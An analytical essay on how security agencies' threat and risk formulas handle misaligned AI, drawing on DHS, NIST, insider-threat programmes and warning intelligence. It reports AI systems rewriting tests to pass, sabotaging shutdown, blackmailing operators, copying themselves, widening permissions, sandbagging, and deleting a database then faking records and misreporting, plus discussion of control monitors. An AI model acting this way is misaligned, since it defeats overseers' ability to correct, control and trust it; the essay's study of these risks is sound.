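# National security threat assessment and the risk from misaligned AI

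## How security institutions assess threats, and what AI misalignment is

National security threat assessment means judging which dangers could seriously harm a country, how likely they are, and which deserve money and attention first. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and homeland security departments all do it. Their analysts usually begin by asking who intends to harm the country and what those adversaries can do.

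AI misalignment fits those questions badly. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It may do great harm with no rival state, thief or criminal behind it, and it may belong to the analyst's own government or to a domestic company. How an analyst who has learned to look for an enemy would assess a danger from their own side's AI depends largely on which version of the method they have in mind, because the official version covers much more than the slogan.

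### The threat formula

The slogan is a rule of thumb:

Threat = intent × capability

The shorthand that threat equals capability times intent goes back at least to 1958, when the American political scientist J. David Singer published "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Singer proposed that a government's perception of threat equals its estimate of another state's capability multiplied by its estimate of that state's intent. He was writing during the Cold War, when each bloc inferred hostile plans from the other's weapons. His formula therefore described what an observer believes, a qualification that the shorthand now omits.

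Because analysts multiply capability by intent, a well-armed ally with no hostile intent does not count as a threat, and neither does an angry group with no weapons. If they added the two terms instead, the ally would count as a considerable threat. Security officials roughly follow the multiplication rule in practice. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but officials in Washington do not worry about them.

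Current guidance still uses both terms. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010), which gives official definitions for the department's analysts, lists intent and capability as the two elements that analysts commonly weigh when they estimate the likelihood of a terrorist attack. It also distinguishes an adversary, which may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both. The chapter on threat in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, is titled "Intent and Capability".

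Multiplying separate scores for capability and intent ignores how each affects the other, a weakness that emerged early when scholars tried to formalize the idea mathematically. Their older models of arms races tracked only capability, and some later ones tracked only the relationship between states, as a proxy for intent. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* starts from the common-sense point that each should profoundly influence the other. A state that feels hostile buys weapons, and a state with new weapons may find new uses for them.

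### The risk formula

Threat is itself one factor in a wider rule of thumb:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do damage, and consequence is the damage. To put a number on risk, analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that an attempted attack succeeds and by the loss from a successful attack (Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*).

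In an example from the DHS lexicon, the chance that a terrorist attempts an attack on a certain system is 5 per cent. Guards fail to stop an attempt 10 per cent of the time, and security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time. The vulnerability is the probability that an attempt gets past both, which is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 if they fail independently. The probability of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or about one in 670. The DHS example ends with this probability of damage. If a successful attack would cost, say, $200 million, the risk, as an expected loss, is 0.0015 × $200 million = $300,000. Better equipment that failed only 15 per cent of the time would halve the expected loss, so on these numbers it would be worth buying at any price below $150,000.

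In the same example, DHS also gives a 20 per cent probability that a natural disaster will damage the system. The chance of damage from either cause is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 20.12 per cent. The disaster, which nobody intends, accounts for all but 0.12 percentage points of this, so an analyst who considered only enemies would miss nearly all of the risk.

### What the official definitions cover

DHS defines a threat broadly, as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to harm life, information, operations, the environment or property. An earthquake is a threat under this definition, and a faulty computer system would be too. FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, repeats the definition in its training material.

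DHS then tells analysts to quantify the threat in one of two ways, depending on whether the hazard is intentional. For an intentional hazard, they estimate the likelihood that an adversary will attempt an attack, taking into account the adversary's intent and capability. For any other hazard, they estimate the likelihood that it will occur, without considering intent. In the official scheme, the threat formula therefore applies only to intentional hazards.

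The lexicon is not entirely consistent about what counts as a threat. It defines a hazard as a natural or man-made source of harm, and according to a note under that entry, a threat is directed at something and a hazard is not. By that test an earthquake is not a threat, yet the definition of threat expressly includes natural occurrences. This small inconsistency suggests that the narrow meaning, in which a threat has somebody behind it, persisted alongside the broad definition. The neighbouring entries also fit the narrow meaning. An adversary is an individual, group, organisation or government, and intent is "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". Harm from negligence, error or unintended failure goes under a separate heading, "accidental hazard".

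Computer security has its own version of the wider method. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US standards agency issued in 2012, sorts the sources of threat into four types:

- adversarial: hostile cyber or physical attacks
- accidental: human errors
- structural: failures of equipment, software or controls that the organisation itself runs
- environmental: disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control

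NIST points out that different sources can produce the same event. A server may go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut, and the assessment has to cover them all. NIST has analysts score adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, meaning how specifically the adversary has singled out the organisation. These scores do not apply to non-adversarial sources such as honest mistakes and hardware faults.

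The guide came out of a joint task force in which NIST's partners were the Pentagon, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and a government committee responsible for national security computer systems (NIST, 2012). Defence and intelligence institutions have thus endorsed a method that covers dangers no one intends. But a printed definition is weak evidence that their analysts use the method when they assess AI.

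### Why the terms do not simply multiply

Critics have long faulted the risk formula, and their main complaint is directly relevant to AI. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that methods built on the formula can misdirect US spending on protecting infrastructure from terrorists. One fault, according to a later summary by Brown and Cox, is that the formula ignores correlations among its terms.

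An invented example shows how much this can matter. Site A is completely vulnerable on half of all days and impregnable on the rest, and an attacker who can tell the difference strikes on every vulnerable day and no others. An analyst who scores each term by its average will put threat and vulnerability at 0.5 each, for a product of 0.25. The true chance of a successful attack on a given day is 0.5, because the attacker strikes on half of all days and always succeeds. At site B, threat and vulnerability are both 0.6 and independent, so the product of 0.36 is correct. An analyst using the formula would therefore rank B as more dangerous, even though a successful attack is more likely at A.

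A careful analyst can fix that error by estimating vulnerability only for the days on which an attack occurs. Brown and Cox describe a harder problem, which is that attackers respond to the defence and even to the defender's analysis. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who understands how the experts work may avoid the top two because they will be guarded, avoid the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, and choose the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, may copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

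Secrecy does not fully solve this, as another of their examples shows. An attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate on one plan and cut its death toll to 100,000, or cover both and cut each toll to 200,000. On the standard analysis, the attacker will choose B because it has the better odds, so the defender should concentrate there. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B will work. The attacker then goes ahead with B if it will work (probability 0.6) and turns to A if it won't (probability 0.4). Concentrating on B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Covering both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Following the standard advice therefore saves 36,000 fewer lives on average,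 because the defender's probabilities left out what the attacker was going to learn.

Ezell and colleagues had assumed that probabilities for terrorism work in the same way as probabilities for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can do research and read the defender's report. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes modelling the contest in two steps. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those responses to choose a defence.

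A committee of the US National Academies took a position between the two camps. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence is sensible, but that multiplying them is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The terms are not independent, and choices that affect one feed back into the others. The committee accepted that conditional probabilities could in principle capture the dependence, but did not think they could capture the feedback.

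The committee judged DHS's models of natural hazards much more favorably, finding those for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. Engineers were already using this kind of calculation to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. In a flood study, the threat is the yearly chance of a given flow of water, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under it, and the consequence is the damage behind the levee. The threat can be estimated separately from the vulnerability because the river's flow does not depend on where the levee is weak. The separation is still imperfect, since a better levee encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when it does fail. But that change comes from residents' decisions over decades, and planners can observe it as it happens.

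The dividing line in this literature is between dangers that adapt to defences and dangers that do not. In practice, this has matched the line between people and everything else. DHS's terms reflect both distinctions. It uses "adaptive risk" for threats that humans cause intentionally and "non-adaptive risk" for natural and technological hazards, which do not change in reaction to countermeasures.

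### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Three terms from the AI debate need the same care, because people often run them together.

An AI system is **misaligned** when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For instance, a company asks an AI coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The agent does this competently, without having crashed or been tampered with by an outsider.

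**Loss of control** means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer constrain, stop or reverse what it does. For example, operators would have lost control of an agent if it copied itself to computers they could not find and kept working there after they shut down the original.

**Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a criminal gang uses one to write ransomware. Security analysts are familiar with this kind of threat, because the gang is the adversary and the AI system is part of its capability.

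The first two are easy to confuse, and even specialists don't agree on what the second means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that they differ widely. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition that covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which arguably includes the agent that rewrote its tests. In US military documents, Stix and colleagues note, "loss of control" can mean that an enemy has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, so defence readers may misunderstand the phrase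 when it is used about AI.

Stix and colleagues propose grading the cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that DHS and other US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and here they have human extinction in mind. They acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact, but the lowest one is based on a threshold that homeland security officials already use.

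They also distinguish loss of control from its causes. Misalignment can cause it, but so can what they call a pure malfunction, such as a software fault that locks engineers out of an AI system running part of a power grid. They argue that solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger, because malfunctions would still happen occasionally. Misalignment also often falls well short of a loss of control. The company with the doctored tests, for example, can switch the agent off and hire a programmer.

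### Three kinds of safety thinking

Experts who all use the word "safety" for these dangers may be thinking about them in quite different ways. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, distinguishes three ways of thinking. Its report grew out of workshops with more than 300 participants. The report received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, but readers can accept the distinction without sharing the institute's worries.

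Analysts who focus on accidents look for failures, brittleness and unlucky combinations of events. Their approach comes partly from the study of nuclear plants and other complex machinery, where small faults can interact faster than operators can follow, and disasters can happen without malice or negligence. Analysts who focus on adversaries look for people who would abuse or attack the system. They consider misuse and tricks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI system will read. Analysts who focus on misaligned agents consider whether a highly capable system might itself become difficult to control.

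Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. An investigator who suspects an accident asks why the agent had permission to delete anything and where the backups were. One who suspects an adversary checks whether an outsider planted the command. A third asks whether the agent deleted the records for its own ends, perhaps because they would have exposed an earlier shortcut. All three lines of inquiry are reasonable, and at first nobody could say which was right, but they lead to different remedies. Tighter permissions help in every case, while searching for an intruder helps only if an outsider planted the command.

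The Federation of American Scientists observes that much AI safety research has been shaped by thinking about accidents, whereas many questions of global risk are adversarial. It traces the disagreement to whom people regard as the actor. People who regard AI as an ordinary, if powerful, technology see humans and their institutions as the actors, and talk of losing control can seem exaggerated to them. Those who expect increasingly autonomous systems begin to count the system as an actor too, so they find a framework built around misuse incomplete.

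The idea of a misaligned agent is also hard to fit into the official vocabulary, at the point that Cox and the National Research Council had criticised most strongly. The Federation lists, as one awkward trait of current systems, that some models recognise when they are being tested. A system that behaved well under test for that reason, and differently afterwards, would be a technological hazard, and no human would have intended the harm. Yet it would be changing its behaviour in response to a safeguard, which only people do in the DHS scheme.

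## The view that a misaligned AI can be assessed as a threat actor

### AI as an actor

The most direct way to include a misaligned AI in a threat assessment is to list it as an actor, alongside states and criminal groups. The Federation of American Scientists keeps the formula of intent times capability and considers whether an AI system could have both on its own. In most of its report, the actors are people using AI. But the Federation also takes seriously what it calls the "autonomous power" view, that a sufficiently advanced system could have its own goals and strategies, and works out how that would affect the formula.

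An AI system could pose a threat without anyone giving it a hostile aim. A system will do better at almost any objective if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids interruption. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, because very different objectives lead to the same intermediate steps. Suppose an agency tells an AI agent to keep a supply network running without a break. Shutting the agent down for maintenance would interrupt the job, so an agent that plans well has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though it isn't hostile and its instructions didn't mention shutdowns.

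In some experiments that fit this account, models with broad goals and an opportunity to disobey have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted being switched off. The Federation regards this evidence as early and limited. Critics reply that many of the set-ups are artificial and that some of the prompts more or less invite the behaviour. Showing that a model can do something under special conditions also doesn't establish that it is likely to do it in deployment.

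The Federation's more original point is that with AI, a vulnerability such as weak oversight may itself produce the threat. This can happen at several stages. Developers train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want, so a system rewarded for answers people like may learn to seek approval instead of accuracy. If developers then reward whatever passes inspection, they may be teaching the system to get through inspections. Finally, operators give the system tools, credentials and data. A model with a bad objective can do far more harm with privileged access to a safety-critical system than by only answering isolated questions.

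If better oversight also makes an AI system less likely to attempt harm, an analyst who scores oversight and threat separately will undervalue oversight. In an invented example, an agency's AI system has a 4 per cent chance of attempting a harmful act in a given year, and overseers have a 40 per cent chance of missing it. The yearly chance of an undetected harmful act is 0.04 × 0.4 = 1.6 per cent. If better oversight halves the chance of a miss to 20 per cent, an analyst who treats the threat as fixed will expect the risk to halve to 0.8 per cent. But if the same improvements, applied in training, also halve the chance of an attempt, the risk falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent. Likewise, neglect that doubled both chances would quadruple the risk. Nobody has measured how closely the two chances move together in real systems.

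For this reason, the Federation counts goal-setting, testing, monitoring and shutdown procedures as part of the security boundary. Many agencies would treat them as matters of engineering quality, so a threat analyst might never see them.

### AI as an insider

The Federation also compares a highly capable AI system to an insider, who is dangerous because colleagues have already given them access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Apollo Research, use the same comparison to argue that the US government should extend its existing insider-risk programmes to AI models.

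Those programmes date from October 2011, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning passed classified files to WikiLeaks. President Obama ordered every federal agency with classified networks to set one up and created a task force to help, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF)*. The White House issued its *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* in 2012.

The official definition of an insider threat suits AI well. It describes the danger that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States, so it covers careless clerks as well as spies. The National Insider Threat Task Force notes in a fact sheet that a person may be deceived into serving an adversary's aims without knowing it. Insider threat analysts are therefore used to assessing people who intend no harm.

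Pistillo and colleagues reduce the definition to two elements: the insider has authorised access and does something that can damage national security. AI models have this access. They run on the Pentagon's classified networks, its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and the National Security Agency reportedly uses models to scan software for exploitable weaknesses.

The evidence for the second element comes mainly from laboratories, where models have blackmailed their operators, secretly reported them to outsiders, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues match each of these behaviours to an official category. Secretly reporting an employer, for instance, could count as an unauthorised disclosure if the material were classified. Models have also covertly widened their own permissions. Pistillo and colleagues do not match this to a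 category, but they regard it as a way for an insider to do more harm. They accept that a model's conduct in a hostile test does not show how it will behave in an office. They also count plain mistakes, which do not require misalignment.

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) has separate chapters on staff training, access to information, network monitoring, and analysis and response. These parts of an insider programme, along with staff vetting, carry over very unevenly from employees to software.

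| Measure for human insiders | What happens when the insider is an AI model |
|---|---|
| Background checks before access | Questions about debts, drug use and foreign relatives are pointless. Pistillo and colleagues propose hostile testing in the setting where the model will work. |
| Continuous vetting | Criminal and financial records are no help, but testers can repeat their tests after every update. |
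| Limits on access | These carry over almost unchanged, as permissions. |
| Network monitoring | This carries over, but it has to block harmful actions promptly as well as report them. |
| Staff training | Colleagues can learn to report odd behaviour by a model. The model itself cannot usefully attend the course. |
| Early help for a troubled employee | Counselling has no counterpart. Operators can withdraw permissions, retrain the model or replace it. |

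Measures that control and record access carry over best to AI, while new kinds of testing would have to replace most of those that depend on a person's history, loyalties or private life.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is fair for the damage, since a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it. The comparison is weaker for the insiders themselves. One employee's disloyalty does not normally spread to the whole department, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy, so replacing one copy with another does not remove it. Models are also easier to test than people. Testers can put a model through thousands of tempting situations before clearing it for work, which no employer could do with an applicant, though this advantage shrinks if the model can recognise a test.

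The rules are also written for human beings. In the web version of the memo, Apollo Research points to a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Pentagon instruction that both refer to "a person", and to a manual for contractors that defines insiders as "personnel". It concludes that the rules do not cover AI models, which may therefore pose more risk than employees, whom a working programme already covers. The insider rules do seem to have this gap, but the government's defences as a whole may not, because in its guide NIST already tells agencies to assess failures of their own software. Apollo also has a professional interest here, because its main work is testing models for this sort of behaviour.

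### Warning intelligence

Insider programmes deal with one system in one workplace. Intelligence agencies also try to detect larger dangers as they build up. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that American analysts developed for this purpose early in the Cold War. Its authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and Kelly is a former FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff.

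In the method known as indications and warning, analysts start long before a crisis by listing the things an enemy would probably do while preparing an attack, such as moving field hospitals towards a border. Each item is an indicator, which intelligence collectors then look for. A satellite photograph of the hospitals on the move is an indication, or evidence that the expected activity is happening. When enough indications accumulate, officials carry out responses they agreed on beforehand.

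In the US military's definitions, both terms refer to what an adversary intends or is able to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues remove the adversary. Their indicators are behaviours that could signal movement towards a loss of control, and an indication is a documented case, whether in a laboratory or in ordinary use. They propose seven indicators, including these four:

- **Scheming:** the system covertly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing aligned. Gaps or inconsistencies in its written reasoning may give it away.
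- **Self-preservation:** the system avoids shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by concealing errors.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** the system obtains tools, permissions or outside help beyond what its operators allowed. Unexpected network connections are one sign.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the system competently pursues an objective that merely resembled the right one during training. A chatbot trained for high satisfaction scores may learn to agree with everybody.

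The other three are manipulation, deception, and a gradual drift away from aligned behaviour.

They then collect indications. In one experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models that their computer would shut down partway through a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In 2025, during ordinary use, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data.

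The last step is a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, similar to the British scale for terrorism. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in ordinary use, and by level 3 these form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

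The deleted database shows how hard the scale would be to apply. As an isolated incident, it belongs at level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and obvious harm. If any one of the level 4 criteria is enough, this single incident at one company would raise the global threat level to "severe". If all of them must hold, officials may have to wait until such incidents are widespread before declaring that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

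Some of their indications also seem too ordinary for a warning system. For example, they count it as goal misgeneralisation that about 12 per cent of some 7,700 AI-generated code files were found to have security flaws. Human programmers write insecure code too, and people would soon ignore an officer who raised the alarm over every such flaw.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody has yet watched an AI system progress from early signs to a full loss of control, so analysts do not know which indicators are necessary steps towards it and which are harmless quirks. Cold War analysts knew roughly what an invasion requires, including fuel, which is hard to hide. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the danger may arise in a way no one has foreseen, and that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. Analysts can still follow the Cold War practice of preferring signs that the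 subject cannot easily fake. For example, network logs stored outside a model's reach would be better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning.

### Planning against capability alone

A warning analyst still has to interpret behaviour. Defence planners have sometimes avoided this by treating intent as unknowable and preparing for whatever an opponent could do. In the threat formula, this means setting intent at its maximum, so threat equals capability.

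The Pentagon adopted a version of this idea in 2001. Through the 1990s it had sized its forces mainly to fight two regional wars at about the same time, with Iraq and North Korea in mind. In the Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, under Donald Rumsfeld, it announced a move to "capabilities-based" planning. It argued that the United States could not know which state or group would threaten it years later, but could anticipate the methods an enemy might use. Planners were therefore to think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it would be or where the war would happen.

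To apply this to an AI system, an analyst would first establish what the system could do with its current skills and permissions. The analyst would then assume that it tries to do the worst of these things, and check which safeguards would still work. If the damage it could still do is intolerable, the operators add safeguards or remove permissions. The UK's AI Security Institute already does something similar. The House of Lords Library reports that the institute's control team designs and tests ways to prevent AI systems from undermining human control, such as having people audit behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. A separate team works on giving the systems the right goals.

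The analogy with 2001 is imperfect because Rumsfeld's planners did not doubt that there would be an adversary, even though they did not know who it would be. With misaligned AI, people disagree about whether there will be an adversary at all.

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has nevertheless reasoned in much the same way. His annual speech on threats to the country, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), given on 16 October 2025, dealt mostly with human threats from terrorists, Russia, Iran and China. Near the end he discussed how terrorists and hostile states already use AI, and then possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and was, on the whole, an optimist about technology. "Artificial intelligence may never 'mean'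 us harm," he said, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

McCallum left the question of intent open and based his case on potential harm. The passage is good evidence that he considers the danger part of MI5's job, although the agency was built to catch human enemies. It shows little about how MI5 assesses that danger, because he gave no method, likelihood or budget. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the warning in a question to the government, which the House of Lords scheduled for debate in January 2026.

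Critics usually complain that assessing threats by capability alone inflates them. By this method, British nuclear missiles would count as a threat to the United States. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, partly because early estimates reflected what Soviet factories could build rather than what Soviet leaders had decided to build. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that only a handful were in place.

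Threat assessments can overestimate an AI system's capabilities. Outsiders find it hard to verify what a system can do, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that some states and companies will exaggerate to deter rivals or attract investors. In a crisis, worst-case assumptions about a rival's AI could drive escalation even if the system barely works. Assessments can also underestimate capabilities, since a model might deliberately underperform on tests (known as sandbagging).

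Threat inflation does less damage when the system is one's own. The Soviet Union could answer an American build-up with more missiles, whereas an agency that restricts its own AI agent provokes nobody and loses only some of the agent's usefulness. The agency can also justify acting without assuming the worst. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would reliably prevent a $500 million incident is worth buying if the yearly chance of the incident is above 1 in 500. The analyst only has to judge whether the chance exceeds that threshold, which doesn't require a precise estimate of the system's goals.

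But that is still a judgement about how the system is likely to behave, which cannot be made from its capability alone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue similarly that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Most officials would probably agree if someone could show them that the probability was near 5 per cent.

### Whether this personifies a malfunction

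Sceptics think that talk of AI actors, insiders and schemers makes roughly the same mistake as opening a counter-intelligence investigation into a navigation system that directed a lorry into a river. Critics cited by the Federation of American Scientists include Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They compare research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic observers read far too much into a few striking episodes.

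The objection has most force against using "scheming" as an indicator, because the word implies a hidden purpose that an analyst can only infer. It has less force against the insider model, whose definition already includes people who do harm unintentionally. It has almost none against planning based on capability, which works the same way whether the harm would come from a deliberate plot or a mechanical fault.

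A defender may not need to settle whether an AI system has anything that could be called intent. It matters more whether the system adapts when it is blocked. An engineer who repairs a leaking valve does not expect the water to look for another way out of the building. But if an AI system is blocked from one forbidden route and tries another to reach the same result, a defender who plans as if facing an opponent will do better than one who waits for the next fault report.

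The shutdown experiments give both sides some support on this point. When Palisade's researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority over the task, sabotage became less common, which suggests that some of it came from confusing instructions. But some models continued to sabotage shutdown at a lower rate, so confusing instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

Personifying a fault can also do harm. An investigator looking for a motive may be slow to ask who gave a coding assistant permission to delete a live database. The insider comparison is most misleading about blame. A human spy can go to prison, but if a model leaks secrets, those who trained it and those who gave it access should answer for it.

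## The view that the threat formula leaves misalignment out and directs attention elsewhere

An analyst who lists a misaligned AI system as an actor, or treats it as an insider, has to decide what to enter in place of intent. Critics of threat assessment expect most analysts to leave that term blank and keep studying rivals, thieves and criminals. Their criticism combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the threat formula cannot represent a danger that nobody intends, which anyone can check by examining the formula. The second is that institutions used to the formula will neglect such dangers, which is a prediction about how people act and how budgets are spent. Repairing the formula might not end an agency's neglect of misalignment, and an agency that kept the formula could still deal with misalignment well under another heading.

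### The problem of zero intent

Suppose a defence ministry scores threats by rating intent and capability from 0 to 10 and multiplying the two. A small militia badly wants to attack the ministry's supply network but has few means of doing so. It is rated 8 for intent and 1 for capability, which gives a threat score of 8. The ministry's own AI agent runs the network and could halt all of it, so it is rated 9 for capability. But it doesn't wish to harm anyone, so its intent rating and threat score are both 0. If the ministry installs a better model next year and raises the capability rating to 10, the score will still be 0. The agent's capabilities are a large part of the reason to worry, but nothing the analysts learn about them can change the score.

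The result changes if the ministry multiplies probability by impact instead. Say the militia has a 10 per cent chance each year of carrying out an attack that costs $20 million, for an expected loss of $2 million. The agent, which scored zero under the threat formula, has a 0.5 per cent chance of pursuing a badly specified goal in a way that costs $4 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million, ten times the militia's.

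An analyst could give the agent a token score for intent, but its ranking would then depend on a number that doesn't correspond to anything the analyst has observed. An intent of 1 gives the agent a threat score of 9, just above the militia, while an intent of 0.5 gives it 4.5, well below. Estimating the likelihood of harm directly is more honest, and DHS already tells its analysts to do this for unintentional hazards.

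That estimate is also uncertain, because there is little history of large failures to base it on. If the true chance is 0.05 per cent, the agent is no more dangerous than the militia. But tests and incident reports can improve an estimate of how often a system misbehaves, even though they cannot change a zero that follows from the definition of intent. The claim that misalignment is left out is therefore correct for the threat formula but wrong for the wider official method.

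### Dangers with nobody to name

To estimate a likelihood, an analyst still has to say what might happen and what would cause it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observe in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people usually attribute harm from AI to either misuse or an accident, in which the system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both explanations focus on the last step before the harm, so they suggest remedies at that step, such as punishing the culprit or hiring a more careful engineer.

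Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk, in which a technology changes circumstances in ways that put pressure on even competent, well-meaning decision-makers to do dangerous things. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to start and widen the war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but they worked as designed and nobody had misused them.

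Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

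Under this scheme, a misaligned agent wrecking a supply network counts as an accident. Structural causes come earlier, for instance when a company releases a model without testing it thoroughly because a competitor is close behind. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), which gives that example, calls for expanding the "standard actor-centric framework" and urges national security professionals in particular to take notice. It also reports that some researchers consider most AI risks structural. That may be true, but such a broad category gives officials little help in deciding what to do.

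Structural explanations can also understate individual responsibility. Somebody at Uber decided to switch off the brake, for example. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

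The hardest case for a threat analyst is one in which no single system goes wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future through a long series of sensible decisions to hand tasks to AI. They reason that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, but if AI did most of the work, governments would collect their taxes mainly from AI profits and would have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy or represented. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. Citizens who wanted to resist would have lost their economic and political bargaining power at about the same time.

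Nobody in this scenario plots against humanity, and each AI system may do just what its owner asks. It is therefore not misalignment in the usual sense, although it could end in a loss of control. An analyst looking for an adversary would find only colleagues trying to save money or keep up with another country. Even probability times impact is hard to apply, because there is no obvious event to assign a yearly probability to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents, and lacking a single defining event.

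The argument is still mostly theoretical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues support their point about taxes by comparing AI profits to oil revenue, which can free rulers from depending on their citizens. Yet Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome probably depends a good deal on a country's existing institutions.

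### When the usual remedy makes things worse

Officials who fear a rival normally try to become stronger, because better missiles or aircraft of their own usually make the rival's attack less likely to succeed. With misalignment, the dangerous system is their own. If its developers make it more capable, it can do more damage, and if they rush it into service, they have less time to find out how it behaves.

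In an invented example, a government can skip a year of testing its AI system to stay ahead of a rival. This lowers the chance that the rival takes the lead from 40 to 25 per cent, but raises the chance that the government's own system fails disastrously from 2 to 10 per cent. Officials count the rival taking the lead as a loss of 100 and a disastrous failure as a loss of 300. The expected loss from the rival falls from 40 to 25, so a threat assessment that covers only the rival shows an improvement. But the expected loss from failure rises from 6 to 30, which raises the total from 46 to 55. With these figures, skipping the tests is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of failure.

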